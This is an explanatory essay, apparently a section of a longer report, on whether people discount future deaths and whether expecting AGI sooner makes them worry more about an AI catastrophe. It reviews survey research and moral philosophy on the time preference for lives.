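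With positive discounting, bringing a harm closer increases its weight or leaves it the same. Under construal level theory, bringing it closer can also reduce its weight, if the essence of the event is more upsetting than its details. In one study, participants listed what they expected to happen on a bad day, either tomorrow or a year from now, and rated how unpleasant each event would be. The bad day a year away seemed worse. The researchers explained that people imagined it as purely bad, while they imagined tomorrow's bad day with some of the usual mix of events.

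For AI, the theory could predict either more or less worry as the date gets nearer. A catastrophe reduced to its essence, the end of humanity, is about as bad as an idea can be. Someone who starts to think of it as a near event may turn to practical details, such as which system would do it and how, find them hard to believe, and worry less. Someone else may be more frightened by details, such as a hospital losing power with her mother inside, and would worry more if a nearer date brought them to mind.

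Time is only one kind of distance in the theory. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) also includes distance in space, social distance and how hypothetical an event seems. A machine takeover expected in 2030 could still feel remote because it seems so hypothetical.

The evidence for the theory's basic claim has weakened considerably. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication in 78 laboratories. In the part about time, 2,941 people imagined doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, and chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each. Those who imagined next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions, compared with 9.1 for those who imagined tomorrow. The estimated difference was 0.08 standard deviations, down from 0.92 in the original study. It was no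 longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had misunderstood the task.

Other participants said next year felt much more distant than tomorrow, but the dates made little difference to how abstractly people thought. The replication didn't test the theory's later steps, from abstract thinking to preferences and judgements. Those steps can't explain much about worry, though, if distance in time barely affects how abstractly people think. The years 2035 and 2060 are also both so far off that most people may picture them equally vaguely.

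## Whether people count future lives for less

Choices about money and traffic fines are a poor guide to how people see a catastrophe, so some researchers ask about deaths instead. They ask people to choose between a programme that would save lives now and one that would save more lives later, and work out how many later lives people consider equal to one life today. Around 1990, American households typically treated six lives saved 25 years in the future as equal to one saved now. Other wordings produce much lower numbers, and with some the preference for the present disappears.

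### Six later lives for one today

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) describes three telephone surveys of American households. About 1,000 households in Maryland considered a delay of 25 or 100 years, 564 around Washington, D.C. started with a delay of 50 years, and a national sample of 1,000 considered 5 or 10 years. The same economists had published their main discount rates in *Rates of Time Preference for Saving Lives* (1992).

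In a typical version, the interviewer said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now unless the government acted. The government could afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Program A would save 100 lives now, and Program B 200 lives in 25 years. A second question then made Program B more attractive to people who had chosen A, and less attractive to people who had chosen B.

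The numbers varied from person to person, so the researchers could estimate the ratio at which half the respondents would choose each programme. For a delay of 25 years, it was about six later lives to one present life. With the exponential formula, that gives an annual discount rate:

(1 + r)^25 = 6

1 + r = 6^(1/25) = 1.074

r = 7.4%

The table gives the median for each delay. The weight of a later life is 1 divided by the number of later lives.

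| Delay | Survey | Later lives equal to one life now | Weight of a later life | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | National | 2.3 | 0.43 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | National | 3 | 0.33 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | Maryland | 6 | 0.17 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | Washington | 11 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland | 44 | 0.02 | 3.8% |

(Cropper and colleagues compound continuously instead of once a year, so their five-year rate is 16.8% where the formula above would give about 18%.)

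A life loses more than half its weight in the first five years of delay and only another tenth in the next five. This could be present bias, or people could be discounting anything that isn't immediate and paying less attention to the length of the delay. The rows come from different surveys, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between Marylanders and other Americans.

Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. Given a choice between saving 100 lives now and 4,000 lives in 25 years, 38% of respondents chose the 100. With a delay of 100 years, 47% chose 100 lives now over 7,000 later. About 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. Someone who chooses 100 lives now over 4,000 later may think that a government should deal with today's deaths first, whatever the numbers. That person is probably not applying a discount factor, and a rate of 7.4%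 a year describes the view poorly.

Other researchers have also found a preference for present lives, though not always such a strong one. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, cite an earlier study by John Horowitz and Richard Carson, which found average rates of 4.5% to 12.8% for delays of three to five years. *Individuals' Rates of Time Preference for Life-Saving Programs in Developing Countries* reports that respondents in six countries in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe gave later lives much less weight than an American sample did. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, include Magnus Johannesson and Per-Olov Johansson's research in Sweden among the studies in which people valued present lives more.

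Graham and colleagues also pass on a warning from Gretchen Chapman, a psychologist who has studied preferences over very long delays. A question that spans the next 100 years mixes respondents' attitudes towards their own future with their attitudes towards people who aren't born yet. A person could care little about her own old age and a great deal about her grandchildren, or the reverse.

Even people's attitudes to their own future years are hard to measure. Economists have tried to infer them from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, since a worker who cares less about later years has less to lose from an early death. Frederick and colleagues describe three such estimates by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore. The first two used the same data but put the discount rate at about 11% and around 2%, and the third put it between 1% and 14%.

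### Why people chose the present

In two of their surveys, Cropper and colleagues asked people who had always chosen to save lives now to explain their choices in their own words. The answers suggest that many were not expressing a pure time preference.

| Reason | National survey (5 or 10 years) | Washington survey (25 or 50 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will provide ways to save people in the future | 23% | 31% |
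| One should live day by day | 21% | 32% |
| The future is uncertain | 11% | 15% |
| The life I save may be my own or a relative's | 7% | 7% |

Of these reasons, only living day by day resembles caring less about a death because it comes later. People who expected technology to help had rejected a premise of the question. The interviewer told them that Program B would save a certain number of lives, but if doctors will be able to save those people anyway, the programme saves no additional lives. A respondent who values present and future lives equally, but sees a five-in-six chance that doctors will be able to do so, would also want six later lives for each present one. Cropper and colleagues concede that people who cited technology may not have answered the intended question, though they add that some may have meant that future generations should look after themselves.

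This kind of optimism may not apply to AI. Someone can reasonably expect better medicine to reduce deaths from pollution by 2050, but with AI the advancing technology is itself the danger. If trust in progress explains much of the discounting in these surveys, people might discount deaths from an AI catastrophe less than deaths from pollution.

Self-interest seems to explain some of the answers, but not many. Older people discounted later lives more, as they would if they were thinking of their own chances of benefiting. For delays of 25 years or more, each extra ten years of age added about 0.7 percentage points to the annual discount rate, so a 70-year-old's rate would be nearly three points higher than a 30-year-old's. For shorter delays, each ten years added about one point. But in the national survey, the 40% who said, when asked, that they had considered the effects on themselves or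 their families were not significantly more likely to choose to save lives now.

Parents with children under 18 at home discounted future lives more than other people did over 25 years or longer, by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over five or ten years, they didn't clearly differ. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. Most of them will still be children in five years, but all will be adults in 25. If so, these parents were thinking about their own children rather than time in the abstract, and the delay mattered because it changed how much protection those children would need.

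### The same choice, asked differently

In 2003 Shane Frederick tested how much such results depend on the wording of the question. He surveyed 401 people using several versions of the choice between present and future lives. In some versions people heavily discounted future lives, but in many others they showed no preference for their own generation. Frederick concluded that each wording leads people to consider some things, such as uncertainty about the future, and overlook others.

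How much people appear to discount future lives can depend on whether a survey uses choice or matching questions. In a choice question, the researcher supplies both numbers, as Cropper and colleagues did. In a matching question, respondents fill in the number of later lives that would be as good as 100 lives now. According to Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, in *How to measure discount rates?*, Frederick compared seven methods and found less discounting with matching than with choice. He suspected that the choices hinted that later lives might be worth less. When an interviewer offers 100 lives now or 200 later, people may infer this because "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question".

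Hardisty and colleagues ran their own comparison with 516 people recruited online. Participants imagined that their city could pay every citizen $300 now or a different sum in 1, 10 or 50 years. Some filled in the later sum that would be just as good, a method called matching, while others chose between sums set by the researchers. Among participants who passed an attention check, the median k, which measures how steep the hyperbolic discount curve is, was 0.74 with matching and 1.59 and 2.55 with the two kinds of choice question. The order of the options also influenced the answers.

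This doesn't make matching the correct method. Participants found choices easier to understand, and their choices predicted real behaviour, such as smoking, better than their matching answers did. Frederick and colleagues also note that people often answer matching questions with a simple rule, such as multiplying $100 by the number of years. They give an example in which two matching questions produced very different rates. When researchers asked what sum in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a rate of about 17% a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, or about 2% a year.

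Graham and colleagues describe a question Frederick asked about fairness between generations. Respondents had to choose between two life-saving programmes. One would save 300 lives in their own generation and none later. The other would save 100 in their own generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Eighty percent chose the second.

On paper, this rules out discounting for most people. Suppose a life in each generation has d times the weight of a life in the one before. The first programme is then worth 300 and the second is worth

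100 × (1 + d + d²)

which is less than 300 whenever d is below 1. Anyone who gave later lives even slightly less weight, and simply added up the total, would have chosen the first programme.

But people may not simply add up lives. They may prefer equal shares because sharing seems fair, even if they would put their own generation first when choosing between two people. Guyse and colleagues found a similar preference for equal shares in a study that didn't compare generations. They asked 101 American students to rate ways of saving 24 lives over three years: all 24 this year, eight in each year, or all 24 in the third year. Someone who consistently valued later lives less should give the highest rating to saving everyone this year, but the students tended to favour spreading the lives evenly. Frederick's 80% therefore shows only that most people reject giving everything to the present, and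 they may still count future lives for less.

### Your grandchildren's generation

Graham and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in a much larger survey. Between 2013 and 2015, the UK's Office for National Statistics put their questions to random samples of British adults in face-to-face interviews. For the questions about lives, people chose between three health policies that would each save six million lives in total. After the first round, the researchers worried that many people had picked the equal option without thinking, so they replaced that option with one that favoured later generations.

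| Lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generations | First version (2,949 people) | Second version (1,924 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million, 2 million, 1 million | 13% | 23% |
| None, 3 million, 3 million | 26% | 22% |
| 2 million in each | 54% | Not offered |
| 1 million, 2 million, 3 million | Not offered | 51% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% |

Anyone who values later lives even slightly less than present ones should choose the policy in the first row, but fewer than a quarter of people did in either version. When there was no equal option, 73% chose a policy that saved more lives in later generations than in their own. People were somewhat less generous to later generations when the policies prevented floods instead of deaths, and 29% to 32% chose the policy that most helped their own generation.

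These results look like the opposite of those from Maryland and Washington, probably in large part because the questions were worded differently. Cropper and colleagues asked about anonymous people at a given date, while Graham and colleagues asked about "your children's generation". Parents' answers fit this explanation. In the British survey, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely than parents to favour their own generation, whereas in the American surveys, people with children at home discounted future lives more.

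Each policy in the British question would start the next year and run for 30 years, so it could save members of all three generations at the same time. A respondent of 60 who chose to save her grandchildren's generation might have been thinking of children alive now rather than of later deaths. Many people strongly prefer to save the young. Cropper and colleagues found that the median respondent treated saving one 20-year-old as equal to saving seven or eight 60-year-olds. The British results are therefore good evidence that people don't put their own generation first, but weaker evidence about how they weigh a death in 2060 against one in 2035.

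A small Dutch survey suggests that people care less about later generations, though this decline may eventually stop. In *Discounting Beyond Death*, Voorintholt asked 138 acquaintances to divide 100 lottery tickets among five future generations. Each ticket gave a generation a 1% chance of living at least as well as the respondent. When people divided the tickets among generations in general, the median respondent gave the second generation about three-quarters as many as the first, and the third about two-thirds as many as the second. These ratios imply discount rates of 1% to 2% a year, far below those in the American surveys. After the third generation, the median rate was zero.

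The method may partly explain the apparent halt. Someone who gives no tickets to the third generation can't give the fourth any fewer, so Voorintholt had to leave them out of the later calculations. The median was based on 135 people for the first comparison and 80 for the last. The people left out had discounted the most.

People discounted more steeply when the victims were their own descendants, and the median weight halved between grandchildren and great-grandchildren. This fits a distinction between time and social distance. People in 2100 are further away in time than people in 2030, but they are also strangers, and a respondent may care less about strangers at any date. Researchers in this field often see social distance as the main obstacle. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024), the researcher Agneman asks how to make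 people feel less distant from those who will live 500 years from now. He and his colleagues asked 1,615 Swedish adults to divide resources between today, 2100, 2300 and 2500, after telling some of them how many descendants they could expect.

If social distance explains most of the discounting, the discounting matters much less for AI. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill in 2035 are alive now, as are many of those it would kill in 2060, and both groups include the respondent's friends and children. Moving the date from 2060 to 2035 therefore changes who the victims would be far less than moving it from 2500 to 2100 would.

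### Doubt and distance together

*The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) is the best recent attempt to separate the effects of uncertainty and distance in time. Its six experiments, with 5,095 Americans in total, varied both how certain a programme was to save future lives and how many generations away those lives were. A typical trade-off was between saving one person today for certain and possibly saving ten people in the future. Someone who only wanted to save the most lives on average would choose the future ten whenever the chance of success was above 10%.

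People gave future lives less weight as the chance of success fell and as the generations became more distant. A drop in the chance of success also affected their choices more when the beneficiaries lived further in the future. Distance mattered even when the researchers specified the odds, which suggests that doubt isn't the whole explanation, although participants may have privately assumed lower odds than they were told.

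This is the strongest evidence here that people discount distant lives for reasons beyond the stated risk. But generations are a coarse measure of time, and a parent who learns that human-level AI is expected in 2035 instead of 2045 is still thinking about the same children.

### Hazards, extinction and future wrongs

Surveys about saving lives may overstate how much people discount a future disaster, because saving lives is a gain, a disaster is a loss, and people usually discount losses less. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, compared money, health and the environment over delays of one and ten years. People discounted gains more than losses in all three areas. They treated environmental outcomes much like money, but discounted health losses less than losses in the other two areas. Venmans and Groom (2021) likewise found a lower pure time preference when they presented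 changes in air, forests and soil as losses.

Research on environmental hazards supports this. In the 1980s Svenson and Karlsson asked people to judge leaks of nuclear waste at different times in the future, and many did not consider later leaks less serious. Hendrickx and Nicolaij, and later Gattig and Hendrickx, also found that many people don't discount environmental risks at all, partly for ethical reasons. Nuclear waste is unusual because it is widely known to stay dangerous for thousands of years. AI has no such reputation, so respondents can more easily imagine that someone will have made it safe by 2060.

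None of these hazards would end humanity. In 2019 Schubert, Caviola and Faber published experiments on how people judge extinction, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

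Most people said the first step was worse. They thought extinction was terrible and that humanity should prevent it, but they did not think it was uniquely bad. Although the first step kills four times as many people as the second, the second also removes every later generation, and most participants seem to have given that little weight. More of them considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers drew attention to its long-term consequences, and most did when told that the survivors would otherwise build a very good future.

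These judgements support the idea that people neglect the far future unless something reminds them of it. They are weaker evidence on whether people see an earlier catastrophe as worse, because the researchers did not vary its date. If people mainly count the immediate deaths, extinction in 2060 should seem about as bad as extinction in 2035, and possibly worse if the population has grown.

A few experiments have found stronger reactions to later events. In 2010 the psychologist Eugene Caruso reported that people judged bad deeds more harshly when the deeds lay in the future than when they lay equally far in the past. He compared the future with the past, so his result doesn't conflict with the idea that people care more about the near future than the distant future. A more direct challenge came in 2009, when Jens Agerström and Fredrik Björklund reported that Swedish participants condemned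 selfish behaviour more strongly if it would happen in the distant future than if it would happen soon.

Agerström and Björklund explained this with construal level theory, arguing that people judge a distant act by their principles and a near one by its practical circumstances, which may include excuses. That explanation has become harder to accept since the 78-laboratory replication found that distance in time barely changes how abstractly people think. Blame also differs from worry. A person may condemn a company more strongly for a reckless AI experiment planned for 2060, yet worry more about one planned for next year.

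### Delays as short as the public's AI dates

Together these studies support only a loose form of the second premise. When Americans choose between lives now and lives later, most give the later lives less weight. Much of this discount comes from doubt, faith in technology and the wording of the question, and it shrinks or reverses when the later lives belong to their children's and grandchildren's generations. Frederick and colleagues suspected that such influences also explain much of discounting in general, and that researchers who removed them all might find a pure time preference of zero.

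A nearer date for AGI could raise worry even if people have no pure time preference, because it could reduce their doubt. But a survey about pollution can't show how much a new AGI date would reduce that doubt.

Most of the studies also use delays of 25 years or more, or whole generations, while many people expect advanced AI within 15 years or so. The most relevant evidence is from Cropper and colleagues' national survey, which used delays of five and ten years. At face value, its medians imply that people give a death about 30% more weight if it is five years away rather than ten. A death ten years away would get twice the weight of one 25 years away, but few people who expect human-level AI think it is that far away.

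Even these figures come from comparing separate groups. Every respondent weighed lives now against lives at a later date, and nobody directly compared two later dates. So people may distinguish sharply between now and later but hardly at all between 2031 and 2036.

People who worry about AI usually have only one date in mind, which may make timing matter even less. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by George Loewenstein in which two groups of students said what they would pay for a $100 restaurant voucher. One group could use it immediately and the other only after six months, but both offered about the same amount. Timing mattered only when the researchers drew attention to a change in the date. Students with the delayed voucher would pay $10 to use it six months earlier, and those with the immediate one wanted $23 to wait.

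If worry works the same way, people who have always expected AGI in 2035 may be no more worried than people who have always expected it in 2060. News that the date has moved closer could still alarm someone who remembers the old date.

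## Whether counting future lives for less is a mistake

Surveys can show that people give later lives less weight, but whether that is a mistake is a moral question. Moral philosophers largely agree that it is wrong to care less about a life only because it comes later, and many economists have said the same. There is more disagreement about whether other reasons could justify favouring the present.

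### The case for equal weight

The argument against pure time preference for lives is short:

1. The date of a harm is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it.
2. Some things that tend to change with the date may be reasons, such as how likely the harm is, how rich the victims are and how close they are to us. But we can count each of those directly.

Conclusion: when those other things are equal, a future life deserves the same weight as a present one.

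Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that from an impartial standpoint a person's happiness is worth the same whenever they live. He applied a similar rule within a single life, but allowed that a week ten years from now could matter more than this week if we will be better able to enjoy it. The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination".

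Both men were close to utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the greatest total happiness, but critics of utilitarianism have agreed with them. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* cites John Rawls, perhaps the best known critic, who also saw no grounds for discounting wellbeing solely because of when it occurs.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares discounting over time with discounting over distance. Our relatives and fellow citizens tend to live nearer to us than strangers do, but nobody proposes discounting deaths by a fixed percentage per yard. A neighbour's death doesn't become less bad because she has moved further away. The comparison won't persuade someone who thinks time is special, but that person has to explain why it is.

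Parfit also shows that using the date as a stand-in for something else can mislead us. If we expect doctors to find a cure for radiation sickness within 400 years, we should expect a leak of nuclear waste 400 years from now to kill fewer people than a leak next year, and we can lower our estimate of the deaths. If we use a discount rate instead, we treat each death as less important, which is not what we believe. We may also get the numbers wrong, because likelihood doesn't fall by a fixed percentage each year. The chance that a buried container has leaked, for example, only rises with time.

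The same problem arises when people discount because money can earn a return. Suppose a policy will cause genetic deformities, and $100,000 would compensate each victim. If investments grow tenfold in 20 years, $10,000 set aside today would compensate a victim 20 years from now. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, but it is just as bad. If nobody is going to pay the compensation, this reason for discounting disappears, but someone using a discount rate that assumes compensation may not notice.

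Wealth is a better reason, at least for money. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, uses a standard formula that separates it from pure time preference:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the discount rate for money, ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference, g is how fast people are getting richer, and θ (theta) is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With Arrow's illustrative values of 1% for ρ, 1.5 for θ and 1.2% for g, the discount rate is 2.8%. Someone who rejects pure time preference would set ρ to zero but still discount money at 1.8%.

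Some of the dispute between economists and philosophers comes from confusing discounting goods with discounting wellbeing. In *Discounting the Future*, Broome (1994) points out that economists usually discount goods that people buy and sell, with sound reasons, while philosophers are thinking of wellbeing. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, but it would be strange to say that a rich person's death is less bad. The reasons for discounting money therefore don't simply carry over to lives.

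### One life against 131

Discount rates that look modest over one year become extreme over long periods because they compound. At 5% a year, the number of lives in a century that would equal one life now is

1.05^100 = 131.5

so a government using this rate would save one person today rather than 130 people in 100 years.

The table compares this with three lower rates. Two come from a dispute between economists over how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. According to Mogensen, William Nordhaus used 1.5% for pure time preference, while Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and allowed only 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity dies out. Arrow tentatively suggested about 1%.

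| Annual rate | Where it comes from | Lives in 25 years equal to one now | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stern, for extinction risk | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1% | Arrow | 1.3 | 2.7 | 145 |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1,710 |
| 5% | Parfit's example | 3.4 | 131.5 | 39 billion |

Parfit himself used the example of nuclear waste because some people had seriously proposed discounting the deaths it might cause. He wrote that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, and he called this conclusion outrageous. (The correct figure is about 300 million, and it passes a billion after about 425 years.) He discussed discounting again in a 1992 essay written with the economist Tyler Cowen.

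The compounding example is a strong argument against discounting at a constant rate over centuries. It is weaker against someone who discounts at 1% for a few decades, or whose rate falls to zero after a while. To show that this person is also mistaken, we have to claim that dates don't matter in themselves.

### Favouring people close to us

Most people think it is acceptable to care more about their own children than about strangers. Even Sidgwick thought that, in practice, each person should mainly look after a limited number of people, usually those closest to him.

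Mogensen uses this idea to defend what he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation consists of our children, nephews and nieces, and the one after that of our grandchildren and their cousins. The tie weakens with each generation, so we may show each a little less extra concern than the one before. This doesn't imply that later people matter less in themselves. A man can care more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking other people have lower moral status.

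Parfit had anticipated this argument and made two objections. He argued that special ties don't justify inflicting grave harm on strangers. The US government may generally put its own citizens first, but it may not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead of Americans. He also argued that the discounting has to stop somewhere, because we owe some concern to complete strangers, and our remote descendants can't deserve less concern than strangers do.

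Mogensen answers the objection about harm with a well-known thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many philosophers think a bystander may divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but the choice looks very different if that person is the bystander's own child. So special ties seem to matter when lives are at stake. But a parent who refuses to divert the trolley kills nobody. Moving the nuclear tests is more like steering the trolley onto strangers to spare one's own child, which is much harder to defend.

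Mogensen accepts that kinship discounting must level off, so the rate can't be constant. Ramsey thought a changing rate would set generations against each other. People in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the low rate suited to distant dates, while people alive in 2000 would use a higher one. Mogensen replies that different generations are different people with different loyalties, so they can disagree without anyone being inconsistent. That seems right, but levelling off also limits how much discounting kinship can justify. Giving people 500 years from now the weight implied by a 1.5% annual rate would mean valuing one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive.

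Kinship also gives no reason to prefer strangers who live sooner to strangers who live later. A Canadian choosing between helping poor people abroad today and helping those who will live there in a century may have no family tie to either group.

Mogensen tries to get around this for decisions that humanity makes together, such as climate policy. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save any two of them, but only by working together. Neither mother has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, everyone alive today may together have more reason to care about the next generation, who are their children, than about later ones. This requires billions of people with no shared way of making decisions to have reasons as a group, and Mogensen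 leaves open exactly how they could. Even if they do, their reason to favor the next generation is kinship, and the date only indicates how close that kinship is.

Arrow's version depends less on family. He grants that the date at which someone lives doesn't seem morally relevant, but he denies that people must always do what impartial morality requires. In his view, each generation may give its own welfare more weight than that of later generations, but it should give at least the distant generations the same weight as each other. For example, we may favour ourselves over people living 200 years from now, but we have no reason to favour those people over people living 300 years from now.

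### How much the present would have to give up

If all generations count equally, the present one may have to make enormous sacrifices. Arrow adapts an argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, in which only the first generation can invest, and every dollar it gives up yields a small benefit each year forever. Without discounting, the benefits add up to infinity, so the first generation should give up almost everything it has.

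Assuming that every generation can invest is more realistic, but the required sacrifice is still severe. In the simple model Arrow uses, the best share of income to save is 1/θ. Estimates of θ are 1.5 or less, so people should save at least two-thirds of their income.

Ramsey had reached a similar result himself. His rule was that a family's saving, multiplied by the benefit of spending one more pound, should equal the gap between its current enjoyment and the most it could ever enjoy. He supposed that the most a family could enjoy was 8 units, that spending £200 a year gave it 3, and that one more pound would then add 1/60 of a unit. A family with £500 a year should then spend £200 and save £300, because

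300 × 1/60 = 5 = 8 − 3

Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow went further and concluded that the rate of pure time preference must be above zero.

Parfit replies that people who find these sacrifices excessive should say so directly. They believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, which doesn't imply that later people matter less. Suppose the same sacrifice today could prevent either a small catastrophe in the near future or a large one further off. A limit on sacrifice gives us no reason to prefer either option, but if we applied a high enough discount rate, we would still choose to prevent the small one.

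Concern for fairness between generations could also reduce the sacrifice. In Arrow's model, a higher θ means more reluctance to make a poorer generation give things up for a richer one. Raising θ from 1.5 to 3 halves the required saving from two-thirds of income to one-third, without any pure time preference. Arrow's examples are good evidence that morality doesn't demand unlimited saving, but much weaker evidence that later lives count for less.

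### What citizens prefer

Another defence of discounting is based on democracy. If most voters care less about the distant future, a government that gives it full weight seems to overrule them.

Parfit answers that this argument confuses whether we are justified in caring less about later effects with whether a government should override a majority that cares less. Democracy is relevant only to the second question. A majority might vote for a war of aggression, but that would not make it right to ignore the victims. Similarly, voters may be entitled to a policy that discounts later deaths and still be wrong to want it.

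Voters have a stronger case for discounting the future when a policy affects only themselves. In a 2019 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations*, Cowen argues that a person's wish to have good things sooner deserves some weight in her own life, even if she can't justify it. Between generations, the people who wait are not the people who had the preference. Few policies affect only the voters who chose them, since most also affect children and people who voted the other way.

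Some of the people who will be alive decades from now are already today's voters or their children. The economist John Quiggin makes this point in *“Future generations” are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012), where he says he has a knockdown argument against discounting future utility. A baby born today may well be alive in 80 years, so a government that discounts everyone's welfare 80 years from now is discounting the old age of someone it already has a duty to protect.

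Ramsey seems to have had two attitudes to the future. Before his 1928 paper, he told a private Cambridge society that he saw time in perspective, as he saw space, and that the eventual cooling of the world had a present value of almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's view that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and the public's in the paper. If so, he wasn't contradicting himself, because people can feel little about the distant future and still think that their government should count it in full.

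### The chance that nobody will be there

Sidgwick made an exception for uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether future people will exist. Stern uses a discount rate of 0.1% a year for this reason. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving another century, so one life now counts as much as about 1.1 lives in 100 years. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo also defends a small positive rate based on probability, to cover outcomes that an economic model leaves out.

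The objection that future people may never exist is the easiest to accept, because it is compatible with giving all lives equal weight. It counts a future life for less only because of the doubt that the person will exist. A constant discount rate is a convenient way to express that doubt, but it is accurate only if the risk is the same every year. It can also count the doubt twice. If we already know that a programme will save 200 people in 25 years, we have assumed that they will be there to save, and should not discount their lives again for the chance that they won't be.

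Extinction risk also can't explain discounting as steep as the public's. The typical Maryland respondent valued one life now as much as six lives in 25 years. To justify that by extinction risk alone, someone would have to believe that humanity has about a 7% chance of dying out every year.

### Which everyday reasons survive

Cropper and colleagues asked people who preferred to save lives now to explain why. Some said they trusted future technology or that the future was uncertain. Both are still good reasons despite these arguments, but only if they apply to the hazard in question. For example, expecting better medicine is no reason to worry less about later deaths from earthquakes.

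People who said that one should live day by day had a much weaker reason. Living that way may be defensible when only one's own life is affected, though Sidgwick would have rejected it even then. It doesn't justify letting other people die because their deaths will come later.

Others said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. Most moral views allow some favouritism towards oneself and one's family, but this supports saving particular people rather than saving people early. The mother of a two-year-old has good reason to care about deaths in 25 years, which could include her child's. Many people in the British survey also favoured their grandchildren's generation over their own, so loyalties don't always fade with each generation, as discounting for kinship assumes they do.

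Some respondents may have meant that future generations should look after themselves. That view is reasonable if helping them would cost us a great deal and they will be richer than we are. But it is a poor excuse if we are causing the harm, as we may be with pollution, because people can't prevent something done before they were born.

If a government's first duty is to its present citizens, that could justify giving some priority to preventing deaths today. But it would hardly justify saving 100 people now instead of 4,000 in 25 years, since most of the 4,000 may already be citizens.

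The mistake Ramsey described is narrower than any of these. A person makes it only if she accepts that the later victims are just as certain to die without help, just as close to her and no harder to save, and still counts them for less. Law and colleagues came closest to finding such people, but their participants may have doubted the stated odds or felt less attached to more distant generations, and neither is a preference about time itself.

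## Whether people who expect AGI sooner worry more

If expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more, then among survey respondents who think AGI will come, those who give earlier dates should be more worried about catastrophe. Few published studies test this directly. The closest evidence links worry to other beliefs about AI or compares whole groups, and several of the groups that expect the fastest progress are the least pessimistic about it.

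### Comparing the right people

Counting only people who think AGI will come can reverse the result. In an invented example, a pollster asks 100 people when AGI will arrive and whether they are worried about a catastrophe.

| When will AGI arrive? | People | Worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Later | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Soon | 20 | 11 | 55% |

Of the people who say "soon", 55% are worried. Of the other 80 people, 34 are worried, or 42.5%. A headline could therefore say that people who expect AGI soon worry more. But the 40 people who say "never" bring down the second figure, and they have little reason to fear a machine they don't believe in. Among the 60 who do expect AGI, those who say "soon" are slightly less worried than those who say "later". (One more worried person in the "soon" group would close the gap, so a real pollster would need a much larger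 sample.)

Comparing people who expect AGI soon with everyone else mostly measures whether people expect AGI at all, because "everyone else" includes those who think it will never arrive. That group can be large, since 72% of the Swedes who answered said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans.

Worry could rise as the expected date for AGI gets closer, then fall among people who think AGI already exists, because in their view it has arrived and the feared catastrophe hasn't happened. A pollster who counted "already here" as "soon" might find no link between dates and worry, even if there was one among people who think AGI is still to come.

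### Surveys that asked both questions

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, Anthis and colleagues asked 1,099 Americans both when the first AGI would arrive and how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. About 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned, and 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The researchers' statistical models relate opinions to age, gender, contact with AI and other personal characteristics. They have published the data, so anyone could test directly whether people who expect AGI sooner are more concerned.

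The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) describes another potentially useful survey, which asked Americans how concerned they were about AI's long-term effects on society and when AI would be able to do various things. Answers to the second question ranged from "already can" to "never", with a "not sure" option. A majority were concerned about the long-term effects.

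A test on the AIMS data would probably understate any link, because so many of the dates are guesses about an undefined term. Random error in either answer weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of dates × reliability of worry)

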